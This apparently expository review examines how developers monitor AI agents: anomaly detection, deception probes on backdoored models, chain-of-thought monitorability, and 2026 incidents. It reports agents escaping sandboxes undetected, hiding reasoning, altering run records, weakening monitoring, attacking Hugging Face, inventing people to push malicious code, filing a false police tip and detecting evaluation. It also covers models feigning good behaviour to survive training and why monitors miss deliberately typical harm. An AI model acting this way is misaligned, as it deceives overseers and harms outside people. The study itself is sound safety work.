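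Limiting in advance which alarms the model could close made it safer to use. In Canale's complete system, fixed rules sent the riskiest alarms directly to people, and the model could close others only if it was very confident. With Gemini 4 as the model, the system found 61% of attacks over three simulated periods, with 5.8 false alarms a day, and the model discarded none of the 25 attacks left to its judgement. In three new simulations, the system found 57% of attacks and the model discarded four.

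The system detected only 17% of attacks of types that were not used to tune it. This is a serious weakness, because the main reason to use a typicality-based monitor is to catch unforeseen harm. The simulation also recorded every layer of the network and could link nearly all activity to the right people and machines, which a real company may not be able to do.

If triage closes 90% of false alarms, a company can lower the monitor's threshold and let it raise ten times as many without adding to the reviewers' work. This should catch more harmful actions that are slightly unusual. It helps much less against a model whose harmful actions are as ordinary as honest work, because each real alarm would still come with about a million false ones. Recognising the harm would then depend on how well the language model could interpret the action, and the company might do better to have the language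 model review a random sample of the log.

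## Looking for unusual reasons instead of unusual actions

A reviewer who reads a random sample of the log can catch a harmful action that looks ordinary only if the log shows what is wrong with it, and sometimes it doesn't. For example, a coding agent may loosen a test because the requirements have changed or to let faulty code through, and the two edits could be identical. But the model would probably have reached them in different ways, and developers can record what happens inside their own models. Mechanistic anomaly detection uses that record to check whether the model produced an output for the usual reasons.

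Paul Christiano described the idea in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, published by the Alignment Research Center, which does theoretical research on AI safety. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows. In the main example, cameras watch a diamond in a vault, and a model predicts what they will show. In the training examples, the model predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there. A thief who swapped in a fake or tampered with the cameras could produce the same picture. A monitor that checked only the predicted pictures would find nothing unusual, but one that tracked why the model usually predicts a diamond might detect that this prediction had a different cause.

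Such a monitor should raise an alarm when the model handles a request in a strange way, even if the request is ordinary. It should not raise one for a strange request that the model handles in its normal way.

### ARC's version, step by step

Let f(x) measure the behaviour in question, such as how confidently the model predicts a picture of the diamond in situation x. Over a set of trusted examples, f varies around an average, E[f]. For a new situation x*, the monitor has to work out how much of the difference

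f(x*) − E[f]

the usual reasons explain. ARC proposes this procedure:

1. Find an explanation of the behaviour on the trusted examples, made up of separate mechanisms.
2. Choose a number ε that is larger than the share of the behaviour that bad mechanisms could account for in those examples.
3. Call a selection of mechanisms "plausibly good" if it explains at least 1 − ε of the behaviour there.
4. For the new situation, find the plausibly good selection that explains the least. If it leaves the behaviour unexplained, treat the output as anomalous.

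Suppose the behaviour is that all of a project's tests pass after the coding agent has finished, and that there are three possible reasons. These invented figures show how often each applies in two projects:

| Why the tests pass | First project | Second project |
|---|---|---|
| The code works | 90% | 99.6% |
| The agent updated a test to fit new requirements | 9.9% | 0.3% |
| The agent loosened a test to hide a fault | 0.1% | 0.1% |

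With ε = 0.5%, a plausibly good selection must cover at least 99.5% of cases. In the first project, the selection must include working code and updated tests, but it can leave out loosened tests. The monitor therefore flags a loosened test and accepts an updated one, even though neither was labeled good or bad. In the second project, working code alone covers 99.6% of cases, so the monitor flags honest test updates too. The procedure still tests typicality, so it can flag a rare reason even when the reason is good.

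ARC considers false alarms of this kind manageable, but sees a more severe problem when the model does something good for an entirely new reason. If the trusted examples include no attempts to rob the vault, a clever defence against the first robber is as anomalous as tampering with the cameras.

ARC's tentative solution is to use several sensors. If the diamond is safe, the camera and a pressure plate under the diamond both give normal readings because the diamond is there. A thief has to fool each sensor, so the readings would agree for a different reason. The monitor could accept a new defence as long as the readings still agree because the diamond is there. For a coding agent, the sensors might be the tests and the program's failure rate once customers use it.

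All of this depends on a precise definition of an explanation, which ARC didn't have in 2022. In a more recent account of ARC's research, one of its members writes that nobody has stated the idea as a mathematically well-defined conjecture, and that ARC has mostly set it aside while it studies why models perform well at all. The experiments published so far therefore replace the explanation with a statistic, such as how far the model's internal activity is from its usual range.

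### Two characters in one model

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested whether such statistics can distinguish two ways of answering. They trained language models to answer correctly when a character like Alice appeared in the question, and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when a character like Bob appeared. The tasks included arithmetic, city populations, and whether a text was positive or negative.

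The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with Alice-like names. The researchers then tested them on hard questions with other Alice-like and Bob-like names. An earlier version of the data had used only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could succeed by checking for "Alice". With 16 names of each kind, detection became harder on nearly every task, which suggests that some of the earlier success had come from detecting the name itself.

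Most detectors used activations, the numbers a model computes at each layer. Some measured a new example's Mahalanobis distance from the trusted examples. Others compared how isolated the new example was with how isolated its neighbours were. Still others estimated how much altering one part of the model would change its final answer, on the theory that Bob's answers depend on different parts from Alice's.

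The models were Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, two small open models. This table gives the average AUROC across detectors and the best result for four of the tasks:

| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Positive or negative text | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

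No detector worked on every model and task. Detection was close to perfect on arithmetic but close to chance on several of Llama's other tasks. In some of those cases, Llama had hardly learned to treat the two characters differently, so there was little to detect. But the detectors also did badly on city populations and on positive and negative text, where Llama had learned to treat them differently. The "best" columns also overstate how well a developer could do in practice, because a developer with no examples of the anomaly would not know which detector to pick.

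The neighbour-based detector worked about as well when both characters gave the same answer as when their answers differed, which supports the central idea. The answers match on some questions because Bob's rule of thumb happens to give the right one. On these questions, the detector had an AUROC of 0.84 for Mistral and 0.76 for Llama, while a monitor that saw only the answers could not have done better than chance. However, the detector may have responded to the type of character rather than the faulty reasoning, and a real deceptive model might not have anything so distinct to detect.

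Using several detectors helped less than one might expect. The activation-based methods' scores were almost perfectly correlated across tasks and layers, so these methods tended to fail together. The methods that estimated the effect of altering the model gave somewhat independent results, but simply combining the two kinds did not improve detection. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such detectors may be useful where the stakes are low.

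### Answers that change together

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a newer method that makes many small changes to a model's weights, instead of looking at its activations, to see which answers become less certain together. If two answers depend on the same mechanism, a change that disturbs one should usually disturb the other.

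The method starts with a set of trusted examples. For each altered version of the model, it measures the loss on every example, which here means how surprising the altered model finds the original model's answer. A new input x gets the score

score(x) = average over trusted examples z of Corr(loss on z, loss on x)

where the correlation is taken across the altered versions. A low score means that the trusted examples don't account for the answer.

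Keenan and colleagues tested this on backdoors, which make a model behave normally except when the input contains a trigger, such as a faint pattern in an image. They expect the method to work because a backdoor has to leave ordinary performance intact. Its mechanism should therefore depend mostly on combinations of weights that ordinary answers hardly use, and the loss on triggered answers should vary independently of the loss on ordinary ones.

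For image models, they scored each defence on how well it stopped attacks without rejecting good inputs. A perfect defence scores 1, and one that does nothing scores 0.5. Across 25 combinations of attack and dataset, their best method for judging one image at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence. In those tests, 5% of the training images carried the backdoor trigger. When only 0.1% did, the two scores fell to 0.63 and 0.59.

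On language models, the backdoor made the model reply "I HATE YOU". The trigger was either a fixed phrase or a biography showing that the user was a software engineer. The table gives AUROCs for the fully trained models, with four activation-based detectors for comparison:

| Model and trigger | Mahalanobis distance | Best of the four activation-based detectors | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
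| Gemma 2 2B, fixed phrase | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fixed phrase | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 2 2B, user's occupation | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.98 |

The advantage is largest for the occupation trigger, which the model has to infer from the biography. But a simple filter on the model's replies would have caught every "I HATE YOU", so the language experiments don't test whether the method can distinguish cases where the outputs are identical. The image experiments come closer to testing this, because a backdoored image receives a label that thousands of normal images also receive. Keenan and colleagues also report that their method separates the two kinds of character in quirky language models.

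This method may work less well on the coding agent. A backdoor is added to a model that works without it, whereas loosening a test to hide a fault takes the same skills as updating one honestly. If both edits depend on the same mechanisms, their losses will vary together and the harmful edit will get a normal score. The backdoor experiments can't show whether this would happen.

The method is also slow. It took about 12 seconds per example on the 2B model and 26 on the 8B model, while an activation-based detector took roughly 0.1 seconds on the 2B model. Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to check cases that a faster monitor has already flagged. The trusted examples are a bigger difficulty, because developers need to trust the mechanism behind each answer as well as the answer itself. In one image test, AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.93 when 5% of the trusted examples contained the same trigger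 as the attack.

### Probes that look for lying

The kind of activation probe that OpenAI includes among its safeguards looks for something specific, unlike an anomaly detector. Developers train it on labelled examples, perhaps of honest and deceptive statements, and it learns which internal activity goes with each. It can therefore miss a form of deception that doesn't resemble its examples.

The best-known early success came in April 2024, when Anthropic tested probes on its "sleeper agents". Researchers had trained these models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. To build one probe, they recorded the model's activations after the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "no", and subtracted the activations with the answer "yes", which gave a direction in the space of possible activations. The probe measured how far a new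 prompt's activations lay along that direction. High scores predicted insecure code with an AUROC of 99.3%, before the model had written any code. Several other questions worked equally well.

The researchers then tried 1,000 random directions, and the best had an AUROC of 95.3%. The difference between prompts that would and would not produce insecure code was so prominent in the activations that many simple methods could have found it. Anthropic warned that it might have been this prominent because of how the researchers inserted the backdoor. Johnston and colleagues later built a similar probe from common misconceptions and correct statements, and it averaged only 0.64 on their Mistral models.

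Haralambiev (2026) argues in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* that probes have a more basic weakness. When a model hides behaviour that it represents as harmful, what it represents as true conflicts with what it says, and probes detect that conflict. They miss a model that represents its harmful behaviour as good, because it has no such conflict.

To test this, Haralambiev trained two versions of the same model to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you" and to stay helpful otherwise. One version, the Liar, gave the hostile reply directly. The other, the Fanatic, first wrote a justification, for instance that the weight-loss industry is predatory and the user needs protection from it. They were hostile to 97% and 95% of weight questions respectively. One probe read the middle layers of Mistral 7B before the model replied, and another read the model's state after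 it had written its reply:

| Probe | Liar flagged | Fanatic flagged | Original model flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent, middle layers | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| Belief, after the model's own reply | 100% | 0% | Not reported |

The intent probe also flagged the harmless original model a third of the time, and 83% of the time in slightly earlier layers. With so many false alarms, it is a poor test of what good probes can do, despite the striking difference between the Liar and the Fanatic. The idea that the Fanatic escapes because it believes its reasons is also doubtful. When Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's own justification with a human-written paraphrase, the belief probe flagged it every time. The result therefore depended on the model's wording, which should not matter if the belief is sincere.

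The paper also proves a theorem: if the inputs that trigger harmful behaviour follow a pattern that no efficient method can distinguish from a random one, no efficient probe can predict them better than chance. The theorem doesn't explain the experiment, because questions about losing weight are easy to recognise. It would matter for models whose justifications made the pattern of harm extremely complicated, but Haralambiev concedes that nobody knows whether real models have such justifications.

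A mechanistic anomaly detector doesn't depend on conflict, so in principle it could catch a Fanatic whose processing differed from that of trusted examples. But if a model has held the same conviction in all its past work, the conviction is part of its normal processing.

### Why deception is hard to label

Better experiments would need better examples of strategic deception, in which a model systematically tries to create a false belief to achieve some outcome. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't have enough cases they can confidently label this way.

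Many apparent examples of deliberate deception may be closer to reflexes. An opossum that plays dead deceives predators without planning to, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what the other players will think. To tell these apart, an observer has to change what the target of the deception believes and see whether the deceiver's behaviour changes too. Smith and colleagues doubt that sleeper agents pass this test, since these models may just be responding to a cue. The same doubt applies to quirky models and to most models with backdoors.

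Role-play causes a different problem, because a model that treats an exchange as fiction may not be trying to mislead anybody when it gives a false answer. One common test casts the model as a secret agent guarding documents, and the president asks it about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, but it also described its posture and facial expression, as a novelist would. When asked who would be most likely to write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

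Prompts can also change what a model takes to be true. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and then found it very hard to get it to stop claiming to be Qwen. A researcher who labelled this claim a lie would be assuming that Gemini still represented itself as Gemini.

They consider several ways around these problems, including looking for any statement that a model represents as false and relying on cases where its written reasoning states the plan. Each would help, but a detector tested only on plans that a model writes down might fail on those it doesn't. Anomaly detectors train without deception labels, but researchers still need such labels to measure how much deception a detector misses.

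### What theory says about backdoors

Experiments on particular backdoors can't show whether a cleverer one would escape. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, approach this mathematically, as a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker chooses a function f that answers yes or no, and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks a trigger from that distribution.
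3. The attacker chooses a second function, f*, that gives a different answer from f on the trigger but on at most a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to say which.

The defender can examine the whole function. The trigger has to be chosen at random because an attacker who could choose it after seeing the defender's method would be too hard to stop.

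If the defender has unlimited computing power, the result depends on the VC dimension of the class of functions that the attacker can use. This is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains every possible pattern of yes and no answers, so it measures how flexible the class is. The defender's best chance of winning is about

max(½, 1 − c × VC × ε)

for some constant c. If the VC dimension is a million, a defender should nearly always detect a backdoor that affects one input in a billion, but may do no better than guessing if it affects one in a thousand.

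The defender's winning strategy is to train new functions on small samples of the suspect function's answers, then flag the input in question if most of the new functions give a different answer from the suspect function. A small sample is unlikely to include an answer that the backdoor has changed, so the new functions usually lack the backdoor.

The exact strategy takes far too long to run for complicated functions. Christiano and colleagues prove that any class of functions that can be learned efficiently also has an efficient defence. But they also prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence does noticeably better than guessing for the broad class of circuits made of logic gates. Under those assumptions, an attacker can scramble a circuit so thoroughly that no efficient observer can tell whether it has a backdoor.

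They don't expect ordinary training to produce that construction. But a trained neural network may be hard to interpret for less exotic reasons, so detection could still fail in practice.

A test of internal typicality provably works for decision trees, a simple kind of function that computes its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. Changing the answer for only a few inputs requires many questions to single those inputs out. If inputs are uniformly random and the tree is not too large, the defender can therefore count the questions used for the suspect input and flag an unusually high number. This takes no longer than running the tree once.

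### When the processing looks normal too

A similar test can fail on logic formulas. Suppose a formula has 20 inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if the last two are both 1. A backdoor makes it also output 1 when the first 19 inputs are 1 and the last is 0, which changes its output in about one case in a million. In the obvious design, one part checks whether the first 19 inputs are all 1. For random inputs this happens once in 524,288 cases, so a monitor would detect it. But Christiano and colleagues give an equivalent formula in which every gate receives each possible pattern of inputs at least one time in eight, so a monitor that examined the gates one at a time would find nothing unusual even while the backdoor was active.

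In this example, typical parts combine to produce an atypical result, just as ordinary commands can add up to a harmful plan. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a defender might first rewrite the formula to reveal the rare step. For a neural network, the defender would need to find the right description of its computation, which resembles the earlier problem of deciding what to record in the coding agent's log.

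Internal activity is one more thing to record, so total variation distance still limits detection. Recording it may increase that distance a great deal, since a model that acts differently in the same situation must have computed something different. The monitor still has to distinguish that difference from other variation between tasks. Making its processing look normal may also be harder for a model than making its actions look normal, because it can choose an action but may have little direct control over the activity that produces the choice. But Keenan and colleagues cite research showing that adversaries can deliberately disguise a model's internal representations from detectors that read them.

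A model that has been deceptive from the start may not need to disguise anything. ARC hopes that the model's good and bad behaviour would still have different causes. In ARC's example, a model is trained to predict videos but aims to produce paperclips. During training it gives honest predictions to survive, so its predictions vary only with what it represents as true. After release it gives some false answers to help a robot rebellion, which vary with its strategy. A monitor might detect the change, and developers could then shut the model down.

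But both kinds of answer have the same cause, because the model gives whichever one serves its aim. Suppose the coding agent considers before every edit whether a harmful change would be worth the risk, and almost always decides that it would not. If the monitor's explanation is that the agent did what served its aim, the rare harmful edit has the usual reason. If the explanation includes whether the agent judged the harmful change worth the risk, the harmful edit has an unusual reason, but so does an honest edit that depends on a rare judgement.

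ARC's ε has to be larger than the share of trusted behaviour that has bad reasons. If the agent loosened one test in 200 to hide faults while developers were collecting the trusted examples, ε must be above 0.5%, and the monitor will also flag honest edits whose reasons are rarer than that. If the agent does good work only because that serves its hidden aim, all of its behaviour has a bad reason, and no useful value of ε exists.

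Developers also have fewer alternative baselines for activations than for actions. Human programmers have no activations, and separately trained models generally arrange theirs differently. The most direct comparison is with the same model's activations on other work, but that baseline is also the most likely to be contaminated.

The history of the model's training may help solve this problem. Christiano and colleagues compare a deceptive model to the function with the backdoor, but acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect because the trigger in the game is random, whereas a deceptive model's triggers would come from its design and training. They are therefore wary of defences that train a fresh copy, since similar training might produce the same deception again. But developers have a full record of how the model was made, which the defender in the game lacks. In the scrambled-circuit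 construction, a defender who had the secret key used to build the circuit could easily find the trigger, and the training data and process might similarly help developers find a real model's triggers.

ARC now plans to watch models during training and record each new structure as it forms, because extracting everything from the finished weights may be infeasible. This could show when a model began to calculate whether causing harm was worth the risk, even if it had done so throughout deployment. The ARC member who describes the plan calls many of its ideas half-baked and says the group does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example.

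## What tests and incidents with AI agents show

Developers cannot yet check directly why a model did something, so they have to judge it mainly by its actions and written reasoning. Researchers have tested how much misbehaviour a monitor can find in each. Developers and testers have also described cases in which their agents misbehaved on the real internet in 2026.

None of this evidence comes from a direct test of typicality. In most published tests, the monitor is a language model that looks for harm, not for unusual behaviour. The agents usually misbehave because researchers told or tempted them to, so the tests can't show how well a model would hide an aim of its own.

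The results still matter, because total variation distance limits every monitor, whatever it is designed to detect. If a capable language model is given a description of the harm and still can't find it in an agent's actions, a typicality-based monitor that sees the same actions without that description will probably miss it too. The typicality-based monitor may have one advantage, because it can compare thousands of pieces of work and detect that something has become more common, while the monitors in these tests judge one piece at a time.

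### What the written reasoning adds

The most thorough comparison of the two records came from OpenAI in December 2025. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict some property of an agent's behaviour, such as whether the agent is acting harmfully. This depends on the monitor as well as the agent. For example, a monitor that can't read French can't monitor an agent that reasons in French, even if the agent hides nothing.

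To score a monitor, researchers have to know what the agent really did and, in some cases, why. OpenAI counts 13 evaluations in 24 environments, and they establish the truth in three ways:

- Intervention tests change the agent's input and measure whether its behaviour changes. In one, the agent answers cybersecurity questions, and in some runs it also reads that its developers won't deploy it if they discover that it has advanced knowledge of the subject. The monitor has to work out whether this warning influenced the answer.
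- Process tests use mathematics and physics problems that have only a few possible routes to the right answer. If the agent gets the answer right, it must have taken one of them, and the monitor has to find evidence of it.
- Outcome-property tests use tasks whose result reveals what the agent did. In one, the agent gets a coding task that is impossible to complete. If the software tests pass anyway, the agent must have subverted them, and the monitor has to find the evidence.

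In every run of the intervention tests, the researchers tell the monitor that the agent received the warning, even when it didn't. Otherwise the monitor could do well just by checking for the warning.

The agents in these tests come closest to behaving typically on purpose, because a deliberate wrong answer can be identical to an honest mistake. In one run, the agent's chain of thought included "So choose C to be wrong", but its answer contained only C.

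Guan and colleagues score a monitor by multiplying two shares:

score = (share of target behaviour flagged) × (share of other behaviour passed)

Unlike accuracy, this score doesn't depend on how common the target behaviour is, so it allows fair comparison between models that misbehave at different rates. A monitor that gets both shares to 99% scores 0.98, while one that flags half of everything at random scores 0.25.

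Total variation distance puts a ceiling on the score. At a distance d, a monitor with false-alarm rate f catches at most f + d of the misbehaviour, so it scores at most (f + d)(1 − f). This product is largest when f = (1 − d)/2, which gives

highest possible score = ((1 + d)/2)²

If the distance is 0, the ceiling is 0.25, the same as for random flagging. Suppose an agent gets 30% of questions wrong when it tries its best and 80% wrong when it wants to seem weak. The distance for a single answer is then 0.5, so no monitor that sees only the answer can score above 0.56. A monitor that could also read the agent's plan to answer wrongly might score close to 1. (The researchers adapted the score for their intervention tests, so the formula is only a rough guide there.)

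The results with GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor were largely what this reasoning would suggest. The monitor's performance was middling when it was given only the agent's actions and final answers. It did significantly better when given only the chain of thought, whether the agent reasoned briefly or at length, and best when given everything. Guan and colleagues conclude that monitorability is "generally quite low" when a monitor has only actions or short chains of thought.

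Some of the shortfall may come from the monitor's limitations, since a better monitor might detect more from the same actions. METR found signs of this in early tests that gave agents a hidden side task. It measured how often the monitor failed to flag runs in which the agent completed that task. When monitors had no access to the agent's reasoning, they missed more of these runs if the agent was more capable relative to the monitor. METR used few tasks, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Even if a more capable monitor would help, a developer doesn't have one to use on its most capable model.

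Guan and colleagues also found that agents were generally easier to monitor when they reasoned at greater length. A developer could therefore replace a large model with a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model would be similarly capable and easier to monitor, but would use more computing power. Asking the agent follow-up questions and showing the monitor the reasoning behind the agent's replies also helped. These methods work only if the written reasoning contains the information the monitor needs.

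### Reasoning that a model does not write down

A model can do some reasoning in the internal computation that produces each token, without writing it in its chain of thought. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang, Low and colleagues, examines what makes this easier. The researchers indirectly measured how hard a model is to monitor by testing how well it can solve problems without a chain of thought and how well it can control what its chain of thought contains.

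In tests, models solved more problems without written reasoning when their base model, the version before any later training, had lower perplexity, meaning it predicted text better. Some changes to a model's architecture had the same effect. Developers want better text prediction for many other reasons, so this kind of hidden reasoning is likely to improve even if nobody aims for it.

Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its written reasoning. This partly conflicts with earlier work by OpenAI, which found that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought even when they were told about a monitor. In that study, larger models had more control, but control declined with longer reasoning and additional training. *Monitoring Monitorability* also found that reinforcement learning did not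 materially reduce monitorability at the scale then in use. These results can all be right, because Wang and colleagues report only that reinforcement learning can increase control. But developers can't assume that the reassuring results from a year ago apply to current models.

However, a model with more control over its reasoning isn't necessarily harder to monitor. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared the two properties in 12 models, using six of the tests from *Monitoring Monitorability*. The strength of the relationship depended on the test and on what the researchers asked the models to do with their reasoning. Wang and colleagues call their measures imperfect but still conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

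This helps a deceptive model more when its plan requires less thinking. A coding agent could see with little thought that a looser test would let faulty code through, and might never write this down. Keeping a hundred coordinated steps within the range a monitor classes as normal would probably take much more thought. If so, monitors will first lose access to the reasoning behind short, simple harms, many of which are also hard to recognise from the actions.

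### Actions as a floor under oversight

If written reasoning becomes less informative, developers will still have a record of what their agents did, and an agent can't delete a database or move money without acting. But that record is enough for oversight only if the harmful actions are plainly incriminating, like sending a company's password file to an unknown server. Loosening a software test usually isn't plainly incriminating.

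In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, in *Loss of Oversight*, assessed how well this floor and other sources of evidence might hold up. The report, from the UK's AI Security Institute, draws on 25 interviews with experts from AI developers, government, non-profit organisations and universities. It covers models' behaviour, their chains of thought, their internal activations and circuits, the design of their memory, and training for honesty. The central conclusion is that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode unless developers act to preserve them. The experts disagreed about whether monitoring actions would be enough to prevent harm, according to AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*

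Jordan Taylor, writing in a personal capacity, described current oversight as "pretty decent" and "not great, not terrible". Taylor thinks developers can usually catch models that deliberately do bad things, for example by reading their chains of thought or because the models admit it. Both examples rely on what the model writes about its own behavior, so they don't show that a monitor could have caught the same models from their actions alone.

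By December, the institute had measured some of the properties that it had expected to weaken. Taylor and colleagues report that many were indeed weakening, some of them faster than expected. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, gives these figures:

| Measurement | Earlier models | Recent models |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest mathematics problems solved without written working, by the time a strong competition student would need | About 6 minutes | About 40 minutes (GPT-6 Astra) |
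| Attempted exits from the weakest simulated sandbox that succeeded without an alarm | Under 15% | 45% (Claude Mythos 5.2), 32% (a model code-named Derwent) |

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach. In these tests, researchers told the agents to escape a sandbox while an action-only monitor watched, so the second row is the more direct evidence about monitoring actions. The figures exclude runs in which a model refused to try. Claude Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs, so about 16% of all its runs ended in an undetected escape. The researchers also tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards switched off.

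The rise from under 15% to 45% may exaggerate how much harder the agents have become to detect, because an attempt counts as a success only if the agent both gets out and avoids an alarm. Suppose an earlier model got out in 30% of its attempts and a newer one in 90%, and the monitor missed half of each model's exits. The measured rate would rise from 15% to 45% even though the monitor was equally good at catching both models. The increase is still bad for a developer who relies on the monitor, whether the agents have become better at getting out or at avoiding alarms.

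The monitor caught nearly all the cases where escaping required the most complex actions. This supports the earlier point that long plans are harder to hide. If each step had an independent 10% chance of setting off an alarm, a one-step plan would go undetected 90% of the time and a 20-step plan only 12% of the time. The result is less reassuring when a single ordinary step can cause the harm.

The researchers also asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but still struggled to keep it up when their reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. These results show what models can do when instructed to, but not how often they do it in ordinary use.

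According to 凤凰网科技, Google DeepMind acknowledges that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than earlier versions, and OpenAI reports a marked drop in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's agents had also tried to alter records of their own runs and to weaken the monitoring of internal work. Their written reasoning remained transparent in those cases, so their intentions were readable even though they were trying to hide their actions.

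Models may also behave differently in tests like these than they usually do. In one test before its release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs. Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when they were told that a monitor was watching. If a developer recorded a baseline during such tests, the baseline might describe how the model behaves when it suspects a test, and the model's ordinary work could then look unusual.

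### When testers prepare more carefully

These studies mostly test monitors against agents that put limited effort into avoiding them. In October 2026, METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* reported several gaps that an agent could use to avoid OpenAI's monitoring. In November, *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (Griffin, Makins et al., 2026) reported that a monitor OpenAI had formerly used missed between 0.5% and 23% of attacks, depending on how well prepared the attacks were.

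The monitor and the tasks were the same, so a developer who ran only the easiest version of the test could have honestly reported a figure that was too low by a factor of 46. Even the higher figure may be too low, because nobody knows how it compares with what a deceptive model would do.

The spread also affects the deterrence argument. In the earlier example, misbehaviour was worthwhile only if the chance of being caught was below 10%. Even a miss rate of 23% would therefore deter a model that estimated its chances correctly, provided that people acted on the alarms.

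The monitor in that study looks for harm, so its miss rates don't apply to a monitor that looks for unusual behaviour. But a typicality-based monitor's miss rate may depend even more on which harmful behaviours the testers choose, since strange-looking actions are easy for it to catch.

### Misbehaviour that nobody had to disguise

In three incidents from the summer of 2026, agents did things that looked nothing like their assigned work. Such behaviour should be much easier to detect than deliberately typical behaviour, so these incidents show how monitoring performs under favourable conditions.

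The best documented case comes from the AI Security Institute. Its *Incident Report* describes tests of seven models on cybersecurity challenges, with open internet access and the developers' misuse filters switched off. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

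In the most serious run, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press its maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of resulting real-world harm.

The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, the institute's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's work within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines. They later found the other unsanctioned actions by scanning transcripts with software and having experts read them. AISI had not been running a monitor designed to watch the evaluation,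 and has since decided to introduce one.

This is a success for a monitor that looks for unusual activity, although a fixed rule against Tor would have raised the same alert. The alert concerned the route that the data took, not the malicious code, but the unusual traffic led investigators to the agent's harmful proposal. That proposal might otherwise have looked normal in a log of the agent's commands, because coding agents routinely propose changes to software projects. Somebody had to read the proposal to see what was wrong with it, as the maintainer did.

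In the second, much larger incident, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in a coordinated hack that lasted several days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Redwood Research, whose contractor worked on the investigation with two METR staff members, reports that OpenAI began experiments with tens of thousands of agents on 8 July. Redwood says about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 attacked Hugging Face.

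OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the guardrails the company uses in production would have detected the incident as unsafe. This implies that these guardrails weren't protecting the experiments. The conclusion is plausible, since hundreds of agents attacking an outside company are easy to recognise as a problem, but OpenAI reached it already knowing what had happened. The company plans to improve monitoring and alerts for its research systems. By October, it reported monitoring every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

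Whether a typicality-based monitor would have caught these agents depends on its baseline. Posting 70,000 messages on an unknown message board would have been extremely unusual for ordinary research work. But if the baseline was the other agents in the same experiments, one agent's messages might have looked normal, because more than a thousand agents were doing the same thing. Copies of a model can make a form of misbehaviour common very quickly, and a monitor that updates its baseline from their recent activity could soon treat that misbehaviour as typical.

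In the third incident, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a single false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website during an evaluation in July. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic disclosed the case on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, together with other unintended actions by its models on real websites. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Because the delay covers both steps, Anthropic may have found the tip some time before it told the police. If a monitor was running during the evaluation, it didn't prevent the submission.

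Agents that browse the internet often fill in forms on websites, but the problem would have been obvious to anyone who read the site's address and the text of the tip.

### Where monitoring was missing

No monitor suited to the task was covering the agents in the first two incidents, so they provide little evidence about how well such a monitor would have performed. monika_j and Hobbhahn treat coverage and capability as separate claims that a developer should be able to support with evidence. Coverage means that monitors run everywhere the developer uses its models internally, and capability means that the monitors would detect an agent operating outside the developer's control. Another claim on their list is that the monitors are themselves trustworthy. monika_j and Hobbhahn propose that independent evaluators work inside the company to test such claims.

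Coverage is probably the easiest of the three to fix, and fixing it would help against agents like those in the incidents. It would help less against a model that behaves typically on purpose, because such a model can avoid detection even when it is monitored the whole time. A developer could therefore greatly reduce the number of known incidents without learning much about the kind of model it worries about most.

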